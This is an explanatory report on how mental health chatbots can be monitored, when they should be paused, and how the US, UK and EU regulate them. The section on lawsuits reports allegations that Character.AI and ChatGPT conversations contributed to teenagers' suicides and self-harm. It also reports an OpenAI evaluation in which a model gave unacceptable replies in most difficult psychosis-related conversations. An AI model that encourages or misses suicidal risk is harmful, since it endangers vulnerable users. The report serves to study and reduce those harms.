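Repeating the GAD-7 and PHQ-9 can identify people who get worse without writing anything alarming, if the service acts on a set threshold such as the one NHS Talking Therapies uses. Repeated testing also produces false alarms. If each monthly questionnaire wrongly indicated deterioration in 3% of people, and the errors were independent, about 31% would trigger at least one alert in a year. Repeating the questionnaire a week later, before anyone intervenes, would remove most of these false alarms.

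The bigger weakness is missing answers, because people who feel worse may stop using the app and never see the questionnaire. The service should report how many people stopped answering alongside the average improvement. It also needs a comparison group to learn whether the chatbot caused any deterioration. If it can't admit everyone at once, it could choose at random who starts first and ask the others to fill in the same questionnaires while they wait.

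Hospital admissions and deaths happen outside the app, so users, relatives and clinicians need a simple way to report them, though relatives may not know that the person used a chatbot. Because the company has an interest in finding that its product was not to blame, someone independent should review the serious cases with the transcripts. A service with hundreds of thousands of users can in principle detect harms too rare to show up in any trial, but only if it records how many people used the chatbot as well as how many came to harm.

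Every change of model calls for a new round of tests, but a service may not know about the change, because many products run on an LLM that another company can update. The FDA has asked how manufacturers could detect such updates, for example through contracts or technical controls, according to a briefing by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). One simple technical control is to send the chatbot the same few hundred test messages every day and look for sudden changes in the replies. Even if the chatbot passes all 300 of 300 test conversations, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 1%, by the rule of three.

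The LLM that scores the tests can change as well. Sprigler, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *CARE-MH*, took a mental health benchmark whose original judging models were no longer available and had newer models score the identical replies. The newer judges gave lower scores on nearly every measure, especially empathy and active listening, while safety scores changed less. A service that updated its chatbot and its judge together could not tell which had caused a drop in scores. Having the new judge score the old chatbot's replies as well would separate the two effects.

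### When to stop

Operators should write the stopping rules before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away bad results. Possible triggers are a confirmed dangerous reply to someone at risk, alarms left unreviewed past a set time, or more serious incidents than expected.

A rule for pausing the service based on incident counts has to allow for chance. A service that normally sees two serious incidents a month will see five or more in about one month in nineteen even if nothing has changed. If it pauses at five, it will sometimes stop for no reason, but if it waits for ten, it may react far too late. It could start an urgent review at five and pause at a higher number.

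Stopping the chatbot can also do harm, because people may suddenly lose something they rely on. Since Limbic's workbook users improved about as much as its app users, a service could switch off the LLM and keep the exercises available as a workbook or scripted program. During the pause, users would lose some convenience but probably little relief.

### Allegations and findings outside the trials

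Most reports of serious harm outside trials come from lawsuits, which describe what one side believes happened. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* reports on suits by families who say their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using Character.AI. NewsRadio WFLA's *Character.AI Files For Bankruptcy, Disney To Buy Assets For $20 Million* (2026) mentions a mediated settlement with one teenager's family. A settlement ends a claim without a court deciding whether it was true.

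Character.AI's parent company filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In a court filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), it cited high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement." The bankruptcy doesn't establish that the chatbot caused any death or that the lawsuits alone bankrupted the company. Bankruptcy normally pauses lawsuits against a company, so some of the families' claims may never reach a verdict.

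OpenAI faces similar claims. A California court has joined the mental health cases involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, which included 33 lawsuits by 1 December 2026, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). In that report, a father alleges that dark philosophical discussions with ChatGPT led his 15-year-old son to suicide. OpenAI has asked the public to reserve judgement until the facts emerge in court. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reports that it is still unclear whether the law can hold the company responsible.

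Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. The complaints allege a range of illegal conduct and share long identical passages, so they are not eight independent accounts of harm.

A user's suicide is weak evidence on its own that a chatbot caused harm. At the worldwide rate of roughly nine suicides per 100,000 people a year, about 80,000 of 900 million users would die by suicide annually even if the chatbot had no effect. Transcripts are stronger evidence because they can show whether the chatbot encouraged the suicide, missed clear warnings or repeatedly urged the person to get help. A terrible transcript can prove that the product failed, though not that the person would otherwise have lived.

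Findings about how models behave are better supported than claims about deaths. In OpenAI's own evaluation, its August 2025 model gave unacceptable replies in 73% of difficult conversations about psychosis, mania and similar symptoms. That is a serious fault in the model, but the figure doesn't measure how many people were harmed.

### The rules in December 2026

In the United States, the FDA regulates software intended to treat a psychiatric condition as a medical device. According to Moen (2026), in *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?*, a status page from an app company, the agency had authorised 1,614 AI-enabled devices by September 2026, none of them a generative product for mental health. Moen also writes that the FDA had done nothing public on the subject since its November 2025 panel, but this overlooks the agency's August 2026 discussion paper on generative devices in general.

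The FDA paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is expressly neither draft nor final guidance. It drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. As Covington explains, the FDA proposes to judge risk by how strongly the software directs the user and how much harm a wrong output could cause. The agency also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before launch in return for robust monitoring afterwards. For a therapy chatbot, that would be reasonable only if the monitoring could detect the harms that the trials were too small to find.

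The FDA is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, which lets selected companies collect real-world data without prior authorisation. MedTech Dive reports that Limbic has entered Unpacked, a service in which an AI voice agent delivers CBT by telephone under a clinician's oversight. SonderMind has entered an app for use alongside therapy or medication, which is not intended for people with suicidal thoughts, mania, psychosis or post-traumatic stress disorder.

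Many products avoid these rules by presenting themselves as wellness tools. US law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating a disease, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026). Under the FDA's January 2026 guidance, a claim to help people "manage stress" counts as wellness, but a claim to help treat an anxiety disorder makes the product a device, according to Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026). Two apps could therefore offer the same thought record but be regulated differently because of their advertising.

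The wellness policy also requires a product to be low-risk. A chatbot that may talk to a suicidal person could well fail that test, but the guidance does not specifically address AI. General assistants such as ChatGPT are largely outside the discussion, although people use them for the same purpose. The chair of the FDA's panel said the panel would not focus on broadly available tools, according to the agency's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). Character.AI called itself an entertainment platform in its bankruptcy filing.

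Some US states regulate mental health chatbots that the FDA does not. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that forbids companies to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists there may use AI for administrative work but may not let it conduct therapeutic conversations. The law exempts self-help materials that are not presented as therapy, so whether it applies also depends on how a product is described. Nevada bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care. Utah allows mental health chatbots but requires disclosure that they are not human.

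New York and California have laws on companion chatbots, which apply whether or not a product claims to treat a condition. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and must tell users they are talking to a machine. From July 2027, California also requires annual reports on how many times operators referred users to crisis services. Those counts will be hard to compare. In the invented example, the same 100,000 conversations would produce 1,141 referrals with one detector and 220 with another.

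In the UK and the EU, too, software becomes a medical device when its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as treating depression. Under the British regulator's 2025 guidance on digital mental health products, whether software counts as a device also depends on how much it does, so a chatbot that adapts treatment to the user may be classed differently from a digital leaflet. The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 expressly excludes software for general purposes or for lifestyle and well-being. Makers must monitor their devices after launch, and in both Britain and the EU they generally have 15 days to report a serious incident, or less after a death.

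In both places, these device duties do not apply to a stress coach or general assistant that makes no medical claim. A health service or employer that buys such a product can still write them into the contract, including access to transcripts after an incident, notice of model updates and the right to switch the chatbot off.
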